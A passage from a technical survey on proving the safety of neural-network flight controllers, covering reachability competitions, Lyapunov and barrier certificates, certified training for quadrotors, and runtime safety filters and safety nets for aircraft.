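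Much of the later work on the same 45 networks concerns single decisions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) measures how much of an input region violates a property, instead of stopping at one counterexample. For one network, it proves that at least 2.35% of the inputs covered by property 2 violate it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of violating the same property. Neither result shows how often an aircraft would encounter those inputs or whether it would then collide.

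*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examines closed-loop safety for VerticalCAS, a related family of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. It builds on an existing proof that certain vertical manoeuvres keep two aircraft apart, and checks whether the networks advise only those manoeuvres. This avoids simulating the aircraft's motion step by step and can give safety guarantees with no time limit.

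VerticalCAS is also part of the annual ARCH competition, in which research groups run their reachability tools on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an ownship about 130 ft above an intruder and descending towards its altitude. The two must stay at least 100 ft apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot responds to each advisory with a medium acceleration, the ownship meets this requirement at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and violates it at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. If the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration that the advisory permits, the ownship meets the requirement only at 19.5 ft/s.

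The same networks can therefore pass or fail depending on how the pilot carries out the advice. The test is weaker evidence about collisions, because it starts when the aircraft are still 25 seconds from meeting. After a violation, they have at least 15 seconds to restore the separation, and a successful proof doesn't cover the last 15 seconds before they would meet.

### Results for quadcopters

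The competition's quadcopter problem has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the commands ten times a second. The drone starts level and not rotating, with an offset of up to 0.4 m from a reference point and a speed of up to 0.4 m/s along each axis. It must settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds.

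CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, could not prove it for the full starting set, but did so in about ten seconds when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower, with positions within 4 mm of the reference point.

Akinwande and colleagues ran a version of the same problem in which the drone's state changes in steps of a tenth of a second instead of continuously. CLIPPER, CORA, CROWN-Reach and a fourth tool, immrax, all gave inconclusive results. This shows that a proof for one model may not carry over to another that looks almost the same, though it doesn't mean that the drone is unsafe in the stepped version.

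The way a model treats time can change whether a controller meets its safety requirement, as happened with a simple pendulum in the same competition. Three tools proved that the pendulum's network meets the requirement when the pendulum moves continuously and the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The requirement fails if the network acts continuously, and Akinwande and colleagues found that it also fails if the pendulum moves in discrete steps. A reviewer should therefore check that the model updates its commands the way the aircraft's computer does.

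Other studies use simpler quadcopter models. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes reachable sets for one second, and *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) shows that a drone avoids obstacles for eight seconds.

| Work | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues, CORA | 12 | 5 s | proved in 33 seconds |
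| Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach | 12 | 5 s | proved in 58 minutes |
| Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach | 12 | 5 s | proved only for a much smaller starting set |
| Akinwande and colleagues, four tools | 12, in discrete steps | 5 s | inconclusive |
| *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds* | 6 | 1 s | reachable sets computed |
| *Learning Verifiable Control Policies* | 6 | 8 s | reachable sets avoid the obstacles |

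The six-variable models contain only position and velocity. They leave out the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so they can't show that a policy driving the motors keeps the drone stable.

Statistical methods can handle systems that are too complex for a proof. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses simulated flights of a hovering quadcopter to compute a set that should contain its path for five seconds with 99.99% confidence. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a neural network to approximate which states of an agile 13-variable quadcopter are safe from collision with an obstacle. This approximation then needs its own check.

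These proofs are still far from covering racing policies. In the competition problem, the network makes 50 decisions in five seconds, while the MonoRace policy, at 500 commands a second, makes 2,500 in the same time. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the computed sets grow faster. They point to the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, which has only four state variables but updates its command 50 times a second for ten seconds. Only CORA completed that proof, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original width. None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or uses camera images.

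The quadcopter model also omits wind and sensor noise, and the proof covers only five seconds. If the final set lay entirely inside the starting set, the same proof would apply to each following five seconds, which is the idea behind an invariant set. But the drone starts within 0.4 m of height zero and ends about a metre up, so the proof can't be repeated this way.

How a network was trained can matter as much as the number of state variables. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) used CORA to check whether a gliding drone stays close to its target path after 20 seconds, with a range of starting values for only one variable. An adversarially trained network passed the check, but an ordinary one did not. In the competition's navigation problem, a small robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to prove this for a network trained with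 ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

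## Training a controller so that a proof is possible

A safety proof for a trained policy fails either because the policy is unsafe from some starting states or because it is safe but its network is hard to bound.

Two networks can compute the same policy but differ in how easy they are to bound. For the altitude policy that commands a climb rate of (430 − *h*)/2, one network might compute this number directly, and another might compute 10(430 − *h*) and subtract 9.5(430 − *h*). Both fly the aircraft identically, so a reward does not favour the first. Between 420 and 440 m, a program that bounds each term separately gets a range of ±5 m/s for the first network and ±195 m/s for the second. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* describes the same effect in a simulated wheeled vehicle. Adding a training term for tight bounds made the computed reachable sets much smaller,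 while the true sets and the vehicle's performance hardly changed.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, applied six existing safe-learning methods to three simulated drone tasks and measured how long the resulting policies could be proved safe. The longest proof covered only 14 steps, or 0.28 seconds, from every permitted start, and the shortest covered one step. One policy stayed safe for 50 steps from 99.3% of sampled starts but could be proved safe for only four.

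When the proof is part of training, the program computes the verifier's bounds while it trains the network, so it can change the network wherever the policy is unsafe or the bounds are too loose.

### Invariant sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Bounds on reachable sets tend to loosen with every step. An invariant set avoids this problem because its proof looks only one step ahead. A set *S* is invariant if, for every permitted disturbance,

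$$x_t\in S\ \Rightarrow\ x_{t+1}\in S$$

An aircraft that starts in *S* is still there after one step, therefore also after two, and so on without limit.

In the altitude example, let *e* = *h* − 430 be the error in metres. The policy halves the error every second and a gust *w* adds up to 1 m in either direction:

$$e_{t+1}=\tfrac12 e_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 1$$

The range from 400 to 460 m is invariant, because an error of at most 30 m becomes an error of at most 16 m. This calculation proves that an aircraft that starts in this range never sinks below 400 m. The range from 429 to 431 m is not invariant, because an error of 1 m can grow to 1.5 m.

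A Lyapunov function *V* proves more, namely that the aircraft also approaches a target state $x^*$. It resembles a measure of energy that keeps falling. Its conditions are

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\ne x^*,\qquad V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)\ \text{ whenever } V(x_t)<\rho$$

with κ between 0 and 1. The states with *V* below ρ form the region of attraction. This region is invariant because *V* cannot rise there, provided that the conditions hold throughout it. Without gusts, $V=e^2$ works for the altitude policy. Halving the error divides *V* by four, so κ is 0.75, and ρ = 900 gives the range between 400 and 460 m. With gusts, *V* is certain to fall only while the error exceeds 2 m, so the proof shows that the aircraft settles to within about 2 m of its target.

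A barrier function *B* proves only that the aircraft stays out of danger. It is non-negative in the safe set and may not fall too quickly:

$$B(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,B(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

For the 400 m floor, take *B* = *h* − 400. Under the altitude policy and the worst gust, the next value of *B* is *B*/2 + 14, so the condition holds with α = 0.5 at every altitude above the floor. A policy that climbed forever would also satisfy the condition, although it would never settle at 430 m. Squires and colleagues used a barrier condition to override commands during flight, whereas the aim here is to prove before flight that the policy satisfies it.

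All these conditions compare one state with the next, so a network verifier can check them over a whole region without following any flight. It is difficult to find a suitable function for a neural controller with many state variables.

### Searching for counterexamples during training

Researchers usually train the Lyapunov function together with the controller. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) describes the usual loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a controller and a Lyapunov function. The verifier looks for a state where the Lyapunov conditions fail, and the learner trains on that state and proposes again.

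Suppose the target is 430 m and the first altitude policy descends at 2.2 m/s for every metre of height above it. From 440 m, the policy descends 22 m in one second and ends at 418 m. The error grows from 10 m to 12 m and *V* from 100 to 144, so 440 m is a counterexample. Training on this counterexample weakens the policy's response until the error shrinks.

An exact solver can also prove that no counterexample is left, but it is slow. Newer versions of the loop look for counterexamples by following the gradient of the violation, which is much faster. Failing to find one this way doesn't prove that none exists, so these versions need a full verification at the end.

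*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) presents an early result for a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. A neural network learned to approximate the flight equations, and the proof covered a box of states around a hover. In 10,000 simulated flights with the original equations, a standard linear controller succeeded 8,078 times. The neural controller succeeded in all of those flights and in some of the others, because its design accounted for the thrust limits.

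*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) relaxed an older condition that required *V* to fall throughout the box. On the planar quadrotor, the search always found counterexamples to the older condition. This is unsurprising, since no controller can keep a drone inside the box if it is at the edge and already moving outward at 4 m/s. The newer condition applies only where *V* is below ρ. With it, the method produced the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that has to estimate its state from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light.

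Training on counterexamples removes violations but does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. The final proof for the lidar version took 8.9 hours.

### Certified training for a hovering quadrotor

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on boxes of states instead of single states. Their measure of violation, slightly condensed, is

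$$g(x)=\min\bigl\{\rho-V(x),\ \max\bigl(0,\,V(x')-(1-\kappa)V(x)\bigr)+d(x')\bigr\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $d(x')$ is how far it lies outside the overall box. The result is positive only if the drone is inside the region of attraction and either *V* falls too slowly or the drone leaves the box. The program computes an upper bound on *g* for each small box by bound propagation and adjusts both networks to bring the bound down to zero. After each pass through the data, it cuts every unproved box in two, along whichever variable helps most.

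Training could satisfy this condition trivially by making *V* large almost everywhere, which would shrink the region to nearly nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when too few sampled states lie inside the region.

For the planar quadrotor, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% needed no further work. The verifier α,β-CROWN loaded these boxes and finished the proof by splitting the remaining 4.4%. The table compares the results with those of the 2024 counterexample method. The last column gives the reported volume of the region divided by the volume of the overall box.

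| Drone's knowledge of its state | Method | Training | Proof | Region as share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 0.06% |
| Exact | Certified training | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Estimated from lidar | Counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 0.0007% |
| Estimated from lidar | Certified training | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

In the exact-state case, the proof was 80 times faster with certified training, but that figure excludes training time. Training and proof together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 for the older method, but produced a region 16 times larger. In the lidar case, certified training was faster even with training time included, and the region was 164 times larger.

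The shares are better than they look, because even the largest ellipsoid that fits in a six-variable box fills only 8% of it. In the lidar case, though, the box itself allows a height error of only 10 cm. The proof also assumes that the flight equations are exact and that there is no wind. The controller has just eight neurons per hidden layer, and it can hold a hover with no obstacles to avoid. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has worked only for systems with few variables.

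The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report includes a benchmark drawn from this work. It replaces the planar quadrotor's flight equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. Each instance covers a random ring of states in which *V* lies between two values, and solving it proves that the condition holds in that ring for a drone that moves as the shallow network predicts. To extend the result to the original equations, someone would have to bound the network's prediction error and show that *V* still falls despite it, just as the proof in the altitude example accounts for gusts.

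### Proving a fixed number of steps

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik prove safety for only the first *K* steps, a weaker goal that leaves the policy freer to manoeuvre. Their drones must fly past five obstacles to a target without tilting too far.

Training starts from an ordinary policy. The program first tries to prove that the policy is safe for one step from every starting state, then for two steps, and so on. Training the policy to be safe at step 20 may make it unsafe at step 12, so the program stores the starting regions that came close to a violation and keeps training on them. It computes the bounds for later steps from those for earlier ones, which cut the time for 20 rounds of training on 20 steps of the planar drone from 152 seconds to 20 seconds.

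A single policy could rarely be proved for every start. In the three-dimensional task, one policy covered 74.7% of the starting region. Wu and colleagues grouped the remaining starts by the kind of violation and trained further policies for them. The drone looks up its policy once, at the beginning of the flight, so an error in its measured position could lead it to use a policy whose proof doesn't cover its true starting state.

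| Task | Proved for all starts | Best of six other methods | Average reward | Reward of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 50 steps (1 s) | 14 steps | 401 | 339–411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 50 steps (1 s) | 8 steps | 364 | 362–374 |
| Three-dimensional drone, fixed obstacles | 15 steps (0.3 s) | 4 steps | 122 | 79–145 |

The reward was close to the best alternative in the planar tasks and 16% below it in three dimensions. These are averages over ten episodes, so small differences mean little.

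The proof covers only the first three-tenths of a second, but a drone could crash in that time. The lowest starts are 5 cm above an obstacle that represents the floor, and a falling drone would hit it in a tenth of a second. For the rest of the ten-second episode, the evidence is statistical. None of 10 million sampled starts led to a violation, which puts the violation rate below about 3 in 10 million for starts drawn the same way.

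Both kinds of evidence concern a simplified drone. A neural network with two layers of six neurons replaces the planar flight equations, and one with two layers of 16 replaces the three-dimensional ones. The proof treats these networks as exact. The drone also starts almost at rest. Wu and colleagues concede that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant set, because a drone that is safe at step 50 may still crash at step 51.

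Two of the same researchers later helped to remove the assumption of a known model. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn a model from flights and add a margin for its errors. They set the margin by conformal prediction, which compares the model's predictions with 1,000 separate flights and picks a margin that should cover the errors in 90% of new ones. If the widened sets avoid every unsafe state for a share *v* of *N* further starts, their bound is

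$$P(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps})\ \ge\ \left(v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Here α is the 10% of flights that the margin may fail to cover, and δ is the allowed chance that the sample of starts is misleading. Ma and colleagues used *N* = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. Even if every start passes, the bound is (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%. Flying the finished policy 2,000 times without a violation would support a safety rate of 99.85% at 95% confidence. At these settings, the method is more useful for steering training towards safe behaviour than for certifying that the finished policy is safe.

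The same experiments show why a verified horizon should be reported together with the reward. Two competing methods did about as well as the new one on verified safety for drones, but their drones had learned to stay roughly in place and earned almost no reward.

Longer horizons remain difficult. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes quadrotor controllers trained for tight bounds. When the horizon was five times as long as in the main tests, the computed sets typically had 18.6 times the volume that sampled flights filled, and splitting reduced this ratio to 6.2. Both figures exclude cases where the bounds became infinite. Other work computes the safe set itself. The method in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) was the only one compared that verified any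 safe states for a 13-variable quadrotor flying through a gate.

### Learning only among certified controllers

A designer can also prove the controllers first and let the learner choose only among those that pass. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of conventional feedback controllers for a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers. The controllers differ in how strongly they correct each error. A neural network picks controllers from the table during the flight but never commands the motors itself.

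If every entry in the table and every switch between entries keeps the drone in the same invariant set, a badly trained network can waste time and energy but cannot make the drone leave the set. Tsai and colleagues tested this by replacing some or all of the network's choices with random ones, over 40 flights each.

| Choice of controller | Average return | Switches per flight | Worst pitch angle |
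|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −1,872.67 | 26.8 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | −1,913.58 | 206.3 | 18.0° |
| 30% random | −2,143.43 | 514.8 | 18.3° |
| Entirely random | −2,352.84 | 987.3 | 18.8° |

The return fell by a quarter while the worst pitch angle rose by less than a degree, and no flight broke a safety limit. In this experiment, the return measured how well the network chose and gave almost no information about safety. It may not measure flying quality well either, since the reward subtracts points for each switch and choosing at random caused 960 more switches.

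Forty flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The paper's proof has a gap because it gives each controller its own Lyapunov function. A controller that lowers its own function may raise another's, so frequent switching can destabilise a drone that each controller could stabilise alone.

In an invented example, a drone has two errors, *a* and *b*. In one step, controller 1 turns (*a*, *b*) into (2*b*, 0), and controller 2 turns it into (0, 2*a*). Either controller used alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if the errors start at (1, 0) and the drone alternates controllers, beginning with controller 2, the errors grow to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and then (16, 0). The experiment chose controllers at random and switched at nearly every one of the 1,000 control steps, so the proof had to cover this kind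 of switching.

The group closed the gap in a second paper. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, require one function $V(z)=z^\top Pz$ of the tracking errors *z* to work for all controllers. If the matrix $A_i$ describes how the errors change under controller *i*, the condition is

$$A_i^\top P+PA_i\preceq -Q\quad\text{for every controller } i$$

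with the same positive definite matrices *P* and *Q* throughout. Every controller then pushes the same function down, apart from a bounded effect of the planned path, and the order of switching no longer matters.

This reduces flexibility. The certified table has 81 entries, whose speeds of response along each axis are within 20% of a middle setting. With a wider table, from 40% slower to 60% faster than the middle setting, each controller was stable on its own, but the same calculation produced no common function with a positive margin. A different kind of proof might cover the wider table.

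The narrow table left the network little to learn. Using the middle controller throughout gave an average hover error of 13.3 mm. The trained network reduced this to 10.9 mm, and the drone arrived 0.009 seconds sooner. In a 2 m/s wind, the drone met its arrival deadline in 82% of flights with the trained network and in all flights with the middle controller alone.

The proof assumes that the drone matches its equations exactly, that no motor reaches its limit and that measurements arrive without delay. "Safe" means only that the tracking errors stay within set bounds, so it doesn't cover avoiding obstacles. Tsai and colleagues simulated flights in which the assumptions fail. With measurements 60 milliseconds late, every flight was safe with the certified table, but only 2% were safe with the wider table. At 100 milliseconds, no flight was safe with any of the tables. The certificate covers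 neither delay, so an operator would have to measure the drone's actual delay and test its effect separately.

Gu and Kumar's method restricts the learner less. It combines a conventional controller with a neural network and limits how sharply the network's output can change with the state. In the altitude example without gusts, the conventional controller might halve the error each second. If the network can add or remove at most 0.3 m for each metre of error, at most 80% of the error remains after a second and *V* still falls by at least 36%. Any network within that limit is therefore safe, and reinforcement learning can search among all of them. The method needs a good estimate of how sharply a network's output can change, because a crude estimate restricts the network far more than necessary. Gu and Kumar's estimate for a quadcopter was more than 2,400 times tighter than that of the method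 they built on.

### What each approach asks for and gives

| Work | Model needed | Where the guarantee holds | Duration | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | exact planar flight equations | 1% of the box with exact state, 0.1% with lidar | unlimited | up to 2 hours of training; hover only |
| Wu and colleagues | small network treated as exact | chosen starts, almost at rest | 0.3–1 s | several policies; 16% less reward than the best alternative in three dimensions |
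| Ma and colleagues | learned from flights | starts like those tested | chosen number of steps | at most 83% guaranteed safety at their settings |
| Gu and Kumar | equations with bounded changes in parameters | a region around the target | unlimited | limited sharpness of response |
| Tsai and colleagues, second paper | exact equations, no delay or motor limits | errors up to about 30 times those at the start of the main tests | unlimited | similar controllers; small gain from learning |

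The regions are hard to compare because they are measured in different variables. For a drone that hovers over one spot, a guarantee with no time limit near the target is more useful than one second of proven obstacle avoidance. A drone that flies between buildings needs the obstacle proof, but would have to renew it every second from a state that the last proof may not have covered.

Most of these proofs can also stop applying when the aircraft changes. For example, a delivery drone becomes lighter when it drops its parcel, so the equations behind the proof no longer describe it. Gu and Kumar's proof covers such changes within stated limits. With the other model-based methods, the developer would have to repeat the proof for each load.

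## Correcting unsafe commands in flight

When a policy is too large to verify, or when a change of load invalidates its proof, an operator can still fly it under runtime assurance. A separate program, the monitor, checks each command before it reaches the motors or control surfaces and replaces any that would lead to a safety violation. The policy can be a network of any size because the safety claim depends on the monitor and the commands it substitutes.

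The monitor must act before the aircraft is about to cross a limit, because by then a diving aircraft may be too low to pull out. It therefore uses a smaller set of states, *S*, from which some command can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

### Switching to a backup controller

One design keeps a simple, trusted controller in reserve. If $u_\pi$ is the policy's command and $u_b$ is the backup's, the aircraft receives

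$$u=\begin{cases}u_\pi & \text{if the predicted next state lies in } S\\ u_b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A hovering drone's backup might brake and hold position. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its backup might level the wings and climb.

The designer can describe *S* by a formula or let the monitor work it out in flight. To do so in flight, the monitor simulates one step of the policy's command, followed by the backup controller, and accepts the command if the simulated flight stays within its limits. Hamilton and colleagues simulate up to 100 steps of the backup, or five seconds, for their pendulum. Simulation spares the designer from writing a difficult formula, but it takes more computing and checks safety only for the simulated period.

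### Making the smallest correction

A switch discards the policy's command even if a slight change would have made it safe. The alternative is to look for the closest safe command:

$$u=\arg\min_{u'}\ \tfrac12\lVert u'-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B\bigl(f(x,u')\bigr)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,B(x)$$

Here *f* predicts the next state and *B* is a barrier function. With α = 0.5, the margin *B* may shrink by at most half in one step.

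A computer can solve this quickly if the constraint is linear in the command. For a fixed-wing aircraft, the constraint is nonlinear, partly because the bank angle enters the flight equations through sines and cosines, so finding the exact answer can take too long.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a filter that plans a short sequence of commands at each step. The sequence must stay within the limits and end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the drone safe. The filter applies the first command, then replans. It needs no barrier function and takes less preparation, but it requires more computing in flight.

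### An altitude floor at 400 m

Squires and colleagues built their altitude barrier around a recovery manoeuvre in which the aircraft levels its wings, holds its speed and pulls up. For a descending aircraft, the margin is

$$B=z+v\,\gamma\,(\tau+\delta)-400$$

where *z* is the altitude in metres, *v* the speed, γ the flight path angle in radians (negative in a descent), τ the time needed to level out and δ the time step of 0.1 s.

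Suppose the aircraft flies at 18 m/s along a path 0.15 radians (8.6°) below the horizontal, losing 2.7 m of height per second. Its wings can produce lift of up to 2.5 times its weight. About one weight of that lift supports the aircraft, and the other 1.5 turn the flight path upward at 1.5 × 9.81 / 18 = 0.82 radians per second. Levelling out therefore takes 0.15 / 0.82 = 0.18 s. With the extra time step, the barrier allows 2.7 × 0.28 = 0.77 m for the recovery.

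At 410 m, the margin is 9.2 m and the aircraft is inside the safe set. At 400.5 m, the margin is −0.27 m and the aircraft is outside the set, although it has not yet crossed the floor. It can still avoid a violation because its descent slows as the path flattens, whereas the formula assumes the full rate of descent throughout the recovery. Under the model's equations, the aircraft loses 0.39 m and levels out at 400.1 m.

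At 401 m, the margin is 0.23 m, so the next margin must be at least 0.12 m. The table compares three commands, based only on the altitude margin. The load factor is lift divided by weight.

| Command at 401 m | Load factor | Margin 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy continues the descent | 0.99 | −0.03 m |
| Smallest correction | 1.34 | 0.12 m |
| Full recovery | 2.49 | 0.51 m |

The smallest correction barely changes the flight path, so the filter must intervene again a tenth of a second later if the policy keeps commanding a descent. The full recovery is rougher but restores the safety margin.

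The full barrier function is the smallest of five margins, which cover altitude, the upper and lower speed limits, and the upper and lower pitch limits. The margins are in different units (metres, metres per second and radians), so the smallest number is often an angle. Mixing units lets the altitude margin shrink faster than assumed in the table, but it doesn't change which states count as safe.

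Squires and colleagues trained a second neural network to approximate the smallest correction. That network sometimes output unsafe commands, so they added a search for a safe command between the policy's command and the full recovery. A simpler version applied the full recovery whenever it intervened. It intervened least often and trained 1.7 times as fast, and engineers can predict its interventions more easily than a network's.

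### Policies that depend on their protection

A policy that trains under a monitor receives the reward for the command the aircraft carries out. Commanding a dive into the ground therefore earns the same reward as commanding the recovery that replaces it, so the reward does not favour the safe command. The policy may then fail when the monitor is off.

Hamilton and colleagues ran the main study of this dependence, using 880 policies that control a pendulum or a docking spacecraft. None of the policies flies an aircraft. The spacecraft must come within 20 m of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s, and its speed limit drops as it approaches. For each set-up, they trained ten policies and tested each one 100 times with protection and 100 times without.

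The table shows docking in two dimensions with policies trained by PPO. The protection is a backup switch that simulates the backup controller.

| Training | Docked with protection | Docked without | Steps in violation per run, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No protection, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Protection, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
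| Protection, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Protection, its commands recorded as the policy's own | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Policies trained with a smallest-correction filter and no penalty did even worse without it, falling from 96% to 23%. But in three-dimensional docking with a backup switch and penalties for intervention, policies docked in 89% of runs with protection and 92% without. On the pendulum, PPO policies succeeded in every run with and without protection, except those that had the protection's commands recorded as their own. Without protection, those policies' runs lasted an average of 65 of the 200 steps. How much policies depended on protection also varied between random seeds.

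A policy can depend on protection to stay within safety limits even if it succeeds about as often without it. In two-dimensional docking, when a formula defined the safe set, policies trained without penalties docked in 85% of runs with protection and 83% without. But without protection, they broke a limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shaping the reward generally mattered more than exploring safely. Policies trained with a penalty but no protection were consistently among the best. However, a policy lost only 0.001 points per step for an intervention, equal to the reward for 8 cm of progress, while it lost at least 0.1 for exceeding the speed limit. A larger penalty for interventions might have prevented more of the dependence, but the study does not settle this.

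The backup switch may also have failed to prevent some speeding. In three-dimensional docking without training penalties, the average return with the switch active was −33. Only the speeding penalty can lower the score that far, so either the spacecraft exceeded its speed limit despite the switch or the penalty and the monitor used different limits.

Later studies have not repeated this comparison on aircraft. Most examine how to train a policy to fly with a filter that stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping the filter on need not reduce performance. If the filter intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, an optimal policy for the filtered system earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe set and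 the dynamics to stay the same. It does not cover the policy without its filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies for a small Crazyflie drone and flew them on the real aircraft. A policy trained without the safety filter followed its path poorly when the filter was applied. Such policies can "chatter", repeatedly commanding a violation that the filter blocks each time. Training with the filter and penalizing the square of each correction made the flight smoother and more accurate. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) notes that training with a filter usually takes longer than training without one and adding it afterwards.

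### A temporal-logic filter for an F-16 throttle

Beirami and Islam designed a filter to enforce their airspeed requirement for the last seconds of a flight. The filter predicts the next airspeed with a linear formula and adds an error margin by conformal prediction. It repeats the prediction over six steps, or 0.6 s, and calculates the worst-case robustness for each reachable throttle setting. It applies a setting that keeps this robustness positive or, if none does, the one with the highest robustness.

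They compared it with an unfiltered policy and with what they call a rule-based temporal-logic shield. As described, that shield only limits how fast the throttle can change and does not evaluate the requirement. Each figure below comes from 20 simulated flights.

| Conditions | Required band | Unfiltered | Rate limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% for 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
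| Small throttle-rate limit, low noise | 4% for 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttle cap, more delay or noise | 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| All disturbances, changed aerodynamics, new target speed | 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest test, the unfiltered policy had eight violations in 20 flights, and the policy with the conformal filter had one in 20. If those nine violations had been spread at random over all 40 flights, the filtered group would have had one or none about 1% of the time, so the filter very probably helped. But one violation in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

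The formal guarantee is much weaker than the test results. Beirami and Islam set the margin to cover 70% of one-step errors in normal flights. Over six steps, the 30% allowances for larger errors add up to more than 100%, so the calibration alone guarantees nothing about the full 0.6 s. The calibration also doesn't apply to the changed aerodynamics. The simulation tracks only airspeed and engine power and holds the aircraft in straight and level flight, so the filter's effect on altitude or stall remains unknown.

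The filter also slowed the response. When the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 ft/s, the policy settled in 2.3 s alone, 4.7 s with the rate limit and 6.3 s with the conformal filter.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A monitor can also correct a network's known mistakes without predicting the aircraft's motion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, simplified open-source relatives of ACAS X. The researchers compare each network with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

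| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point however good the network is, so a worse network only makes the store larger. Computing an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs one answer per second.

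The guarantee applies only at the grid points. The system rounds each real state to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, they lie 9° apart and the rounded angle can be off by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 ft, an error that large shifts the intruder's apparent position by almost 800 ft, more than the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. An earlier safety net that Christensen and colleagues describe covered whole boxes of states, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

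The table itself may also give bad advice, which a safety net would reproduce. Christensen and colleagues' HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s, so it omits the combination of slow drone and fast intruder in which Bak and Tran found many collisions. Christensen and colleagues caution that a full ACAS Xu version would be considerably larger.

### How protection can fail

A wrong model is the most general danger, because the monitor checks each command using a predicted state. In the altitude example, which assumes still air, a downdraught of 3 m/s would push the aircraft down another 0.85 m during the 0.28 s allowed for recovery, more than doubling the height needed. If the altimeter read 3 m too high, the monitor would miss the violation altogether. The designer can allow for such errors by raising the filter's floor, but the added margin must cover the worst wind and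 sensor error that the operator expects.

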